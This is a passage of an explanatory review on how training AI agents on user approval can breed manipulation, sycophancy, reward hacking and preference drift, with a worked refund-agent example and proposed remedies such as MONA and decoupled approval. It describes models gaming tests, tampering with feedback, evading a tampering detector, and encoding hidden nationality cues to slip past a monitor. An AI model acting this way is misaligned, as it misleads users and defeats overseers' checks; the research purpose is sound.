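Williams and colleagues admit that parts of their experiment are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who do something risky don't always enjoy it. But a simulation is enough to show that approval can teach a safety-trained model to manipulate people, which was their aim. They don't estimate how often this would happen in real products. Simulating users also allows comparisons that would be impossible with people, such as giving the same man two different personalities and changing nothing else.

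How far the result applies outside the experiment depends partly on whether real users are gameable. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, and give four reasons why real feedback is flawed. Sharma's study of Claude partly supports them, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that could distort their beliefs or values. But gameable users may be harder to identify in practice than in the experiment, where notes described them as gullible.

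Language models may also be poor stand-ins for users in unintended ways. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that model judges often failed to prefer the revision that had fixed a real user's complaint. A simulated audience could make the same mistake and reward fluent text that a person with a real problem would reject. El and Zou raise the possibility that their audience simply likes writing that resembles its own. But they also note that people may increasingly use AI agents to shop for them, in which case a sales model trained on simulated buyers would have been trained on something close to its real customers.

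Approval was also the only reward, unlike in most products. Meta kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety when it trained its chatbot on hearts, and Han and colleagues reported nothing like the encouragement of drug use seen in the therapy setting. The other rewards may have prevented such behaviour, or ordinary users may not have rewarded it, but the results don't show which.

The size of the models is a weaker objection than it first appears. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and argue that better training methods would make manipulation more effective. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini and increased its appeal in the sales task by up to 8 points, but they give no figures for harm. OpenAI's systems blocked them from training it on election material but allowed training on sales and social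 media.

Some later evidence suggests that a model's size is a poor guide to how well it manipulates. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu and colleagues tested how often models could manipulate the votes of other models. GPT-5.2 succeeded 65.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.4%, while the much smaller Seed-OSS-36B succeeded 91.7%. A lower rate could mean less skill or more reluctance. These models were following prompts and had not been trained on votes, so the results don't show whether training on approval would lead a current frontier model to manipulate.

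### Evidence from a chatbot in use

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, these predictions agreed well with the developers' usual measure of quality. But after a failed experiment, the developers concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

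They describe four problems with the predictor. Users often gave no rating to an early clarifying question and a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Ratings also tended to come at the end of a conversation, as Meta's hearts had, and the predictor learned to favour flattery, much as in the ChatGPT episode. Some uses, such as romantic role-play, had a very different balance of positive and negative ratings from others, so the predictor could score a reply by recognizing the type of conversation instead of judging the reply's quality. The predictor also gave too much weight to how happy the user was before the reply.

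This confirms, with real users, that a model can get high predicted approval through features that have little to do with good work, though none of it involves lying about bookings or singling out vulnerable people. The developers kept the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies in rejection sampling, which is similar to El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning. Approval therefore still had some influence on which replies the chatbot learned from.

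## How small biases in feedback grow into drift

Approval can change an agent a lot even when it counts for little in each update, because the small effects add up over many updates. We can use the shop's refund agent to work out how quickly this can happen.

### The refund arithmetic

Suppose the agent gives unjustified refunds with probability p = 0.05. Conversations with unjustified refunds average 4.8 stars, and correctly handled ones average 4.1. After each round of conversations, the software multiplies the probability of each behavior by exp(0.5 × its average rating), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The 0.5 sets how strongly the agent responds to ratings. All these numbers are illustrative.

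Rescaling cancels whatever the two ratings have in common, so only the gap of 0.7 stars matters. In terms of odds, p / (1 − p), each round gives

new odds = old odds × exp(0.5 × 0.7) = old odds × 1.42

| Round | Odds of a refund | Probability of a refund | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% | 4.14 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 18% | 4.22 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 46% | 4.42 |
| 9 | 1.23 | 55% | 4.49 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 78% | 4.64 |
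| 16 | 14 | 93% | 4.75 |
| 20 | 58 | 98% | 4.79 |

The average rating goes up in every round, so a manager who watches only that number sees a service that keeps improving.

An agent that starts with probability p reaches one half after ln((1 − p) / p) / (0.5 × gap) rounds. Starting at 0.1% instead of 5%, it still gets there in round 20. With a gap of only 0.05 stars, an agent that starts at 5% needs 118 rounds, or about 25 days at one round every five hours, the pace of Cursor's retraining. The gap can also come from a source other than customers' tastes, as it did for Composer's broken tool calls, which gained theirs from a rule about which examples to discard.

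Some real training methods follow the same rule. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives it for training that penalizes distance from the previous version of the model, where each update adds a step to the logarithm of the odds. Other methods, such as ordinary gradient ascent, start more slowly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives equations for gradient ascent in which, with two possible actions, the log-odds rise in proportion to 2p(1 − p) × gap. At p = 0.05, they rise about a fifth as fast as at p = 0.5, so the habit stays rare for longer and then spreads more abruptly.

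The formula is only a rough guide for an agent with a memory, but well-rated notes can build up in a similar loop. *MemEvoBench* (2026) turns this loop into a safety test. After each of three rounds, the software stores the agent's response in memory, and a simulated user praises risky shortcuts and criticizes safe responses that have a drawback.

### Why steady pressure can look like a collapse

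In the refund model, the log-odds rise by the same 0.35 every round, but the probability rises by two percentage points in the first round and almost nine in the ninth. Infrequent testing makes the change look even more sudden. Suppose the agent starts with a refund probability of 0.1% and the shop tests it with ten queries every ten rounds. The shop will most likely see no refunds at the start, none at round 10, about five at round 20 and ten at round 30. It would naturally look for something that went wrong after round 10, even though the log-odds rose by the same amount in every round.

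A single remembered event can also produce a similar curve. In Shao's simulated shop, behaviour collapsed around round 60, apparently because of one well-rated refund found in the logs. If that explanation is right, the log-odds should have been roughly flat before the refund and then jumped, and deleting the note about the refund should undo much of the change. Under steady pressure, the log-odds rise from the beginning, and deleting any one conversation makes little difference.

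Ten queries can't distinguish these cases, because an agent that gives refunds 0.1% of the time and one that gives them 3% of the time will both usually give none. Hundreds of queries or repeated runs could. If the change is set off by an accident that has a 2% chance of happening each round, it will take 50 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 50. If steady pressure causes it, and each round has many conversations, the change should come at nearly the same time in every run.

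Chance still matters under steady pressure if the behaviour is rare, because nobody can rate a refund that the agent hasn't given. If the agent gives a refund in 0.1% of conversations, about nine in ten rounds of 100 conversations will contain no refund.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this kind of growth in 325 training runs. Small models practised programming problems and could earn full reward through a loophole, for example by writing their own easy tests. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploited the loophole, which corresponds to round 9 in the refund model. Runs with identical settings reached onset at different times. A model that cheated more at the start sometimes reached onset later, so the starting rate alone predicted the timing of onset poorly.

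Training conditions also affected when the cheating began. More attempts per problem could make it start earlier, probably because the model discovered a rare exploit sooner. Cheating also started earlier when training began with easy problems than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order left the hard problems for later, when correct solutions were too rare to compete with cheating. In the refund model, that would mean the gap changed during training, and a fixed gap is probably that model's least realistic assumption.

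Their simulator also works with log-odds, but it learns the size of each step from real runs and allows cheating on one problem to make cheating on others more likely. Using ten runs of a small model, it predicted the median onset of cheating in a larger one with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five runs of the larger model itself were off by 23.5%. The rewards came from automatic tests, so the result supports the arithmetic of repeated updates but doesn't show how customers' ratings behave.

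Warning signs may appear before the behaviour becomes common. In the training runs of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a score based on direct probes of the model crossed its threshold near step 124, about 40 steps before the rate of cheating reached a sustained 25%. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) classifies the onset of reward hacking as gradual in 67% of cases, sudden in 24% and intermittent in 9%. An onset that looks sudden could still follow a gradual change that was not visible.

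### Anchoring the agent to its original policy

Developers often add an anchor, which is a penalty for moving away from the original policy. The agent then maximizes

expected rating − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the original policy, π is the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over all actions of π(a) × log(π(a) / π₀(a)). It is zero if the policies are identical and large if the new policy favours actions the original rarely took.

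The best policy under this objective is the original one with each probability multiplied by exp(rating / β) and then rescaled. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective as a constant minus β times the divergence from that policy. A divergence can't be negative, so nothing scores higher. For the shop,

final odds = (0.05 / 0.95) × exp(0.7 / β)

The agent's refund rate settles at about 10% with β = 1 and about 64% with β = 0.2, however long training continues. Without an anchor, the agent passed these rates in rounds 2 and 10. The anchor therefore limits the drift, but a weak anchor still allows most of it.

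The anchor also has to stay fixed. If the shop uses each new release as the anchor for the next, then even with β = 1 the odds double with every release, and refunds reach 64% after five, although each release looks close to the one before. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that repeatedly updating the reference can cause tilt to accumulate in diffusion models, which mostly generate images. The original refund arithmetic is the same process with β = 2 and a new anchor every round.

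An anchor restrains good changes as much as bad ones. Suppose the agent had started by handling only 5% of lost parcels correctly, and customers rated correct handling 0.7 stars higher. With β = 1, the share handled correctly would stop rising at 10%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out which behaviours grow under anchored training. When the pressure is weak, a behaviour's probability changes by roughly p(1 − p) × gap / β, where p is its probability in the original model. A behaviour that the original model almost never or almost always shows will therefore hardly change. For the shop with β = 1, the formula gives a change of 3.3 percentage points, while the exact answer is 4.6.

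They also measured how often the gap favours the wrong behaviour. They took factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies then made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, and an average over all prompts could hide both changes. Under strong selection pressure, even the average for a single prompt can mislead, because a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores may outweigh many ordinary ones.

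### When the agent changes its audience

So far the gap between the two ratings has not depended on what the agent does. In a real shop, news of easy refunds would attract customers who want them, and other customers might become less satisfied with a plain answer.

Suppose refunds earn p − 0.2 stars more than correct handling, where p is the share of cases in which the agent gives a refund. Correct handling then gets slightly better ratings until the agent gives refunds more than 20% of the time, after which refunds do. An agent that starts at 5% will drift towards giving none, but if a generous Christmas promotion has left it at 25%, it will drift towards refunding everyone. In both cases, the newest ratings will favour the policy the agent has drifted towards.

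Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that appear when that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, or error, on a data point z. Retraining chooses

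θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it has influenced returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that appear after its own release. Stable and optimal models can differ because retraining fits the latest data without accounting for how the next model will change them.

Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With illustrative numbers, the chance of heads is ½ + 0.1X + 0.3θX, where X is +1 or −1, and the model predicts ½ + θX. Repeated retraining moves θ from 0 to 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, until it settles at about 0.143, where the predictions match the coin's actual chances. But θ = 0.25 gives a lower average squared error, 0.225 against 0.230. Its more extreme predictions are slightly wrong, but they make the coin more biased and therefore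 easier to predict. A model that is "optimal" in this sense may therefore succeed partly by changing people rather than serving them.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function has a suitable shape; otherwise, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. They also show that, under further conditions, stable and optimal models are close together.

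How close a stable point is to the best choice depends on the problem. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a case in which the only stable point is the worst possible choice. In a version with simple numbers, the model picks θ between −1 and 1, the world responds with z = 0.75θ, and the loss is ½θ² − θz. For any fixed z, the best choice is θ = z, so retraining shrinks θ by a quarter each round until it approaches 0. But once the world has responded, the loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0. Each round therefore raises the loss on the data that follow, even though it lowers the loss on the data already collected.

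Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. Hardt assumes that part of the outcome depends on something the model can't influence, such as the quality of a video, and proves that retraining can recover the ranking set by this "stable signal" even if the model's influence is much stronger. When that influence is strong, retraining needs either a penalty on large predictions or rescaling after each round. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10% on its quality. Under the basic version of the model, the error shrinks by a tenth each round, so about 22 rounds remove 90% of it.

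But a stable signal can reflect something other than quality. Customers like getting money back whatever the agent does, so a model that finds the stable part of their ratings may learn this preference for refunds. The theorem is also about models that predict outcomes and doesn't cover the refund agent with its tipping point at 20%.

### Learners that profit from changing their inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learner will exploit its influence on future data. The paper defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to drive them away is present whenever doing so would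 raise the score, but it remains hidden if the training method wouldn't teach the recommender to do it.

In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its past self. Cooperating takes away half a point now and adds one point in the next round. The researchers trained the learner only on its current reward, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

They then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that always cooperates averages half a point more per round than one that never does, because it keeps collecting the benefit of its own previous move, so it gets copied even though no learner was trying to improve its future. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more likely.

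Even without copying, a simple method called Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The learner usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated it tended to receive the bonus from earlier cooperation, which made cooperating look more valuable than it was.

In a simulated news service, adding the copying step made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests more. The audience typically ended up with a single type of reader. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations would influence readers, the relevant result is the additional change, which appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate. Moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from changes they had made, largely solved the problem in the small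 tests but not in the news service.

A company does something similar if it gives several versions of an agent to separate groups of customers for weeks and keeps the version with the best ratings. A version that has driven away its critics gets its final ratings from the customers who stayed. The company might therefore select a version because it changed its audience, even if each version was trained on only one conversation at a time. These experiments make that plausible, though they used very simple learners and no real customers.

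### Selection without foresight, and planning to win approval

Selection can spread the refund habit even if the agent doesn't know that ratings exist. An agent that plans to win approval, by contrast, chooses an action because it predicts the action will please the rater.

Selection during training can strengthen planning for high ratings as well as crude habits. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore when planning would prevail over the habits. Suppose the shop's agent handles ten kinds of request, each with its own trick for getting five stars. The habit of using one trick gains strength only from its own kind of request, but working out what the customer will rate highly can gain strength from all ten. A wide variety of rated tasks could therefore favour planning even if it starts out rare, provided that it gets more reward than the habits early on and carries over between tasks.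 These conditions are assumptions, and the model still needs testing against real training runs.

Ordinary ratings won't reveal which of these has happened. Besides telling the agent that a conversation will go unrated, the shop could switch to expert raters who dislike unjustified refunds, and truthfully tell the agent about the change. An agent that plans for ratings should stop giving such refunds immediately. A habit at 98% would weaken only as new ratings came in, and with the gap reversed it would take 12 rounds to fall below 50%. The message shouldn't sound like an order, because an agent that follows instructions would then stop too.

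The shop could also disable refunds and see what the agent does. If the agent starts offering discount codes or flattery that earlier training never rewarded, it is probably seeking approval by other means. An agent with only a refund habit has no particular reason to do that.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful or unproductive behaviour. An agent that wants reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An agent that wants to keep its influence in later use has a reason to refuse, but a well-behaved agent does too, which makes a refusal hard to interpret.

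An agent may give up a good rating now for better ones later without planning, since the learners that cooperated with their future selves did the equivalent without any foresight. Better evidence of planning would be an agent that makes such a sacrifice as soon as it reads a new fact about how ratings work, before any update could have rewarded it.

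## Training objectives that remove the incentive to court approval

An anchor penalty limits how far high ratings can spread the shop's refund habit, but it also limits useful changes. Researchers have proposed training objectives under which an agent gains nothing by influencing the people who rate it.

That influence runs along a chain:

action → rater's state → rating → next policy

When an agent gives a customer a refund, the customer cheers up, comes to expect refunds and leaves five stars, and training then makes refunds more likely. The agent can also earn a high rating in a more welcome way, such as by finding the customer's lost parcel. Developers who see only the ratings can't tell these cases apart. The proposals differ in which step between the agent's action and the training update they block or discount.

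### Putting the goal out of the agent's reach

An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it can steer the learning toward a goal that is easier to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. The mother would recommend banking and the father medicine. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the child gets more reward by asking the mother. A shop would create the same problem if it let its agent choose which customers to survey about good service, because the agent could survey only people who had just received a refund.

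Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "unriggable" if the agent's behaviour can't change the goal it should expect to end up with. Let h be the full history of what happens, π the policy, and R the reward function the agent learns. The sum over all histories

Σ P(h | π) × E[R | h]

must then be the same for every π.

An agent can still manipulate its reward without changing the expected goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch that makes the reward depend on the other side winning. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one that must win, so the expected goal hasn't changed. But the agent will flip the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

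An "uninfluenceable" process rules this out. The goal may depend only on μ, the facts about the world that the agent can discover but not alter:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The history now matters only as evidence about μ. Ratings can still inform the next policy, but the agent can't use them to change the policy's objective.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of an envelope to explain how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximize whatever reward someone will write in the envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If the instruction instead refers to the reward someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. The shop could approximate this by taking its standard of good service from customers the agent has never served.

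A test of the idea used a small grid, where money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step cost 0.1. In one version, both parents would have said doctor. The ordinary learner avoided asking them, which left its goal split evenly between banker and doctor, and collected the money. It valued this result at 4.9, but its true reward was −0.1. The uninfluenceable learner fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

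The drawback is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If the shop later finds that its standard overlooks something important, any procedure for correcting the standard may give the agent a new way to influence its own goal.

### Rating an action the agent didn't take

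Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider a personal assistant that regularly asks its user for a satisfaction rating. It may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. Their remedy separates the action that affects the rater from the action that the rating trains:

1. In situation s, the agent draws two actions, a and k, independently from its policy.
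2. It carries out a.
3. It asks the rater about k.
4. Training changes the weights in the direction rating × ∇ log π(k | s), the same policy gradient that Cursor used for Tab.

Suppose an explanation of the shop's rules deserves a score of 1 and a needless refund deserves 0, but a refund improves customers' mood enough that they add 3 to any score they give. Under ordinary training, refunds score 3 and explanations score 1. Suppose instead that the shop uses decoupled approval and the agent takes each action half the time. Customers are then in a good mood half the time, whichever action they are asked to score, so refunds average 1.5 and explanations 2.5. Explanations lead by one point, as they would if refunds had no effect on mood.

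Uesato and colleagues prove that if such a boost adds the same amount to every answer, it cancels out of the average update. The agent draws a and k independently, so the boost multiplies the average of ∇ log π(k | s), which is zero.

Experiments tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The software stored each agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so an agent could change its feedback by pushing the blocks apart.

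| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

An agent trained on feedback it couldn't alter also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so decoupling reduced tampering to about the accidental rate. Most of the improvement came from an earlier change, training each action on approval of that action alone. The detector had worked well on an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

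The approval in this test came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was much more reliable than a customer's would be. The proof also depends on the boost being the same for every answer. If a refund instead raises customers' approval by 3 when they are asked about refunds and by nothing otherwise, explanations lead by 1 − 3p, where p is the share of cases in which the agent gives a refund. Training therefore favours refunds once p exceeds a third. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and suspect that decoupling may still work while they are rare.

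Decoupling also requires the rater to judge something that didn't happen. A customer who has just received a refund can hardly say how satisfying an explanation would have been, so the shop would probably need a supervisor to answer instead.

### Giving no credit for a changed customer

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their objective lets an agent respond to the delicate part but gives it no credit for changing it. An action a gets the score

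U(a, Z₀)

This is the total reward if the agent took action a while the delicate state followed Z₀, the course it would have followed after some default action.

Suppose a flattering reply earns 3.7 stars for its content and another 0.8 for improving the customer's mood, while a plain reply earns 4.0 for its content and doesn't affect the mood. Ordinary training favours the flattering reply, 4.5 to 4.0. If training instead calculates the rating as if the customer's mood were the same as after a plain reply, the plain reply scores higher, 4.0 to 3.7.

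In the paper's example, a long path to ice cream is worth 1 and a short path is worth 10, but someone is standing on the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. The path-specific agent values the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long path. It would still take the short path if the person fell in by accident. Similarly, a shop's agent could adapt to a customer's bad mood without any incentive to put the customer in a good one.

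For a more realistic test, they used the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues' study and treated readers' tastes as delicate. The objective slowed the change in tastes with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, since even random recommendations shifted tastes somewhat in this simulation. Krueger and colleagues' remedy of moving learners between environments slowed the change at first but eventually increased it.

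An agent with no incentive to change people can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a delicate state "stable" if such side effects are unlikely to do harm, but acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. If customers learn to expect refunds just by receiving them, the shop's problem could continue under this objective.

It also requires a model of what would have happened otherwise. For effects that unfold over several steps, experiments can't establish this without further assumptions. The shop would have to separate a customer's pleasure at good service from their pleasure at flattery. The paper does show that decoupled approval and Armstrong's counterfactual method fit the same framework, with different choices of what counts as the default.

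### MONA and far-sighted approval

Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action for ratings that arrive much later. Suppose the shop's agent falsely tells a customer that refunds are almost never possible, then grants one. A supervisor scores the false warning 0.2 and would score an honest opening 0.5, but the delighted customer leaves 5 stars instead of the 4 that honesty would have earned. Training favours the false warning because its total is 5.2, compared with 4.5 for the honest opening.

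Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut the link between an action and later ratings. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training makes each action maximize only

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happened next. In the shop, the comparison is now between 0.2 and 0.5, so the honest opening wins. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

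"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" describes training Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two tasks with two steps each. In the programming task, the model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made poor code look good. With the same scoring at each step, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on tests it hadn't seen.

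In the other task, the model removed an applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalized mentions of nationality did not detect this. Changing only the nationality in the application greatly reduced the ordinary model's accuracy but did not affect the MONA model's.

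The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for deceptive agents. Two-step tasks are still very different from the work of an agent that runs on its own for hours.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits the original paper's third test, in which an agent on a grid can block a camera and then collect its reward twice. In the original team's released data, ordinary training led to this cheating in 91.5% of cases. MONA led to none, and its agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier. The best version of this setup also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has learned so little has had little chance to learn to cheat, so this result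 is weak evidence that an imperfect overseer is safe.

MONA doesn't address tricks that earn reward in a single step, and the paper gives sycophancy as an example. If an agent gets five stars immediately for granting a refund, training will still favour the refund unless the overseer's disapproval outweighs the stars. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) supports this limit with a test in which a language model learned some of the same tricks, such as stacking several questions in one reply, whether it was trained on single replies or whole conversations. A short horizon was not enough to prevent these tricks, since the model learned them even when there was no later rating to win.

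*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy for ratings that users give too early, and it is nearly the opposite of MONA. Raters see a simulation of the consequences before they give a rating. In three simulated consultancy tasks, models trained on these ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ratings.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found that the hints about nationality came back in the loan task when they based approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The model had learned to steer the copy through the tone of its summaries. Approval that depends on outcomes rewards any method that produces a good-looking outcome, including ones nobody has noticed.

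For a shop's agent, whose tricks are mostly simple, showing raters the consequences is probably the better choice. MONA makes more sense where an agent can plan further ahead than its overseers can follow. But it also rules out good plans that the overseers don't understand. In January 2025, its inventors recommended closer monitoring instead for the systems that existed then.

### Which version of the user should judge

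All of these proposals rely on a person's judgement, which may change as that person uses the agent. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, so the assistant can satisfy either her earlier preference or her present one, but not both.

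The problem is harder when the assistant caused the change in the user's preferences. Suppose Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and values the first one he sees at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, so he values each later one at 100. If each is scored by Bob's opinion at the time, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. An agent that plans three or more steps ahead to maximize this total will therefore convert him.

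Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. These five show the range:

| Whose judgement counts | Reason for choosing it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | That person is living through it | Making the user easier to please can pay |
| The user at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections to being influenced don't count |
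| The user at the start | Changing the user's mind later seems to earn nothing | The agent may hold users to wishes they would have outgrown |
| The user as they would have become without the agent | It allows for natural change | The agent can't help users improve on that course |
| Every version the user could become | None is worse off than without the agent | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

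Using a goal recorded earlier means judging the agent by the user's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with those that use the preferences the user would have developed without the agent. Neither choice guarantees that the agent won't influence people. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that serves his original wish will push him into that life and keep him there.

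Shortening the horizon is also an incomplete solution. It removes the incentive to convert Bob, but it can favour clickbait, because readers click now and lose trust later. MONA's overseer could score clickbait lower for that reason, but the overseer is also a person and may come to share the opinions of the agent's users.

The shop can mostly avoid this problem because its refund rules don't depend on what customers have come to expect. A tutor or a therapy chatbot has no such rules, since changing the user is part of its job. Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose wishes count, and they hope AI systems can do the same.

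### The case for learning after release

Behdin and colleagues argue that developers who stop training an agent at release to avoid the problems ratings cause give up performance indefinitely. The world is too complicated for any agent to master before release. Customers, laws and companies' goals also keep changing, and the agent's own actions alter what it will face next. The best agent therefore keeps learning from a reward signal for as long as one is available.

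Their evidence includes the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 began matching drivers to riders with a system that keeps learning from completed matches. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, annual revenue rose by more than $30 million, and pickup times improved. To check safety, Lyft alternated between the old and new policies and compared the results. Behdin and colleagues also argue that a fixed policy is not the safe option, because it either gets worse as the world changes or depends on people to step in.

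Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to cases where a signal "exists and can be trusted", and a supporter of the four proposals can answer them on this point. They count click-through rates and acceptance rates as reliable. These rates reliably measure clicks and acceptances, just as star ratings reliably measure how pleased customers were, but they may not measure good service. They also count a recommender's effect on its users' preferences as a reason to keep learning, although retraining on those preferences may amplify the change.

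A company can therefore decide whether its agent keeps learning separately from what signal it learns from. The shop could update its agent every night on a supervisor's verdicts, or on whether customers had to contact the shop again about the same parcel, and use star ratings only to spot problems. Decoupled approval and MONA are also ways of learning, and a company could use them for as long as it sells the product.

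*DeepInnovator* (2026) describes a research agent whose training similarly separates feedback from scoring. One model writes comments to help the agent revise its work, and another decides whether the revision is better, so the agent can't raise its score by echoing the comments. The agent could still learn to exploit the scoring model.

This reply has its own drawbacks. Cursor Tab, the code-completion tool, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and no panel of experts could judge more than a tiny fraction of them, so a more trustworthy signal would mean much slower learning. Uninfluenceable learning conflicts more directly with Behdin and colleagues' position, because they want agents to adapt when a company's goals change, whereas Armstrong's method requires designers to settle the goal in advance.

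### Agents with fixed weights and a memory

A frozen model has no training objective to edit, but if it has a memory, designers can change the rules for saving and retrieving notes. The four proposals were all tested on agents in training, so any claim about how well they carry over to frozen models rests on reasoning rather than tests.

Armstrong's approach is the easiest to adapt. The shop can define success in writing before the agent starts work, keep the definition where the agent can't edit it, and have separate software choose which customers to survey.

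Decoupled approval needs an adjustment when an agent's memory labels notes by a score threshold. The software could draw a second possible reply in each conversation, ask a reviewer about it and save the verdict, but the threshold would remove the cancellation that makes the method work. In the earlier example, a good mood raised the average score to 1.5 for refunds and 2.5 for explanations. If every score above 1 counts as a success, the memory will label both as successes. It would be safer to ask the same reviewer about both replies at once and save only which one was better, since a good mood that favours neither reply can't change their order.

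With a path-specific method, the software could rank notes by the rating a customer would have given in an ordinary mood. This requires the same difficult estimate as in training. The software would also have to remove remarks about how delighted the customer was, because the model reads the text of the notes and such remarks could influence it regardless of the ranking.

MONA carries over least well. The software can save a supervisor's verdict on each step, given before anyone knows the outcome, so that a final five-star rating doesn't count as approval of every earlier step. But a model that learned to plan during its original training can still predict, within a single conversation, that a false warning now will make the customer more grateful later.

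## Safeguards in memory, release testing and monitoring

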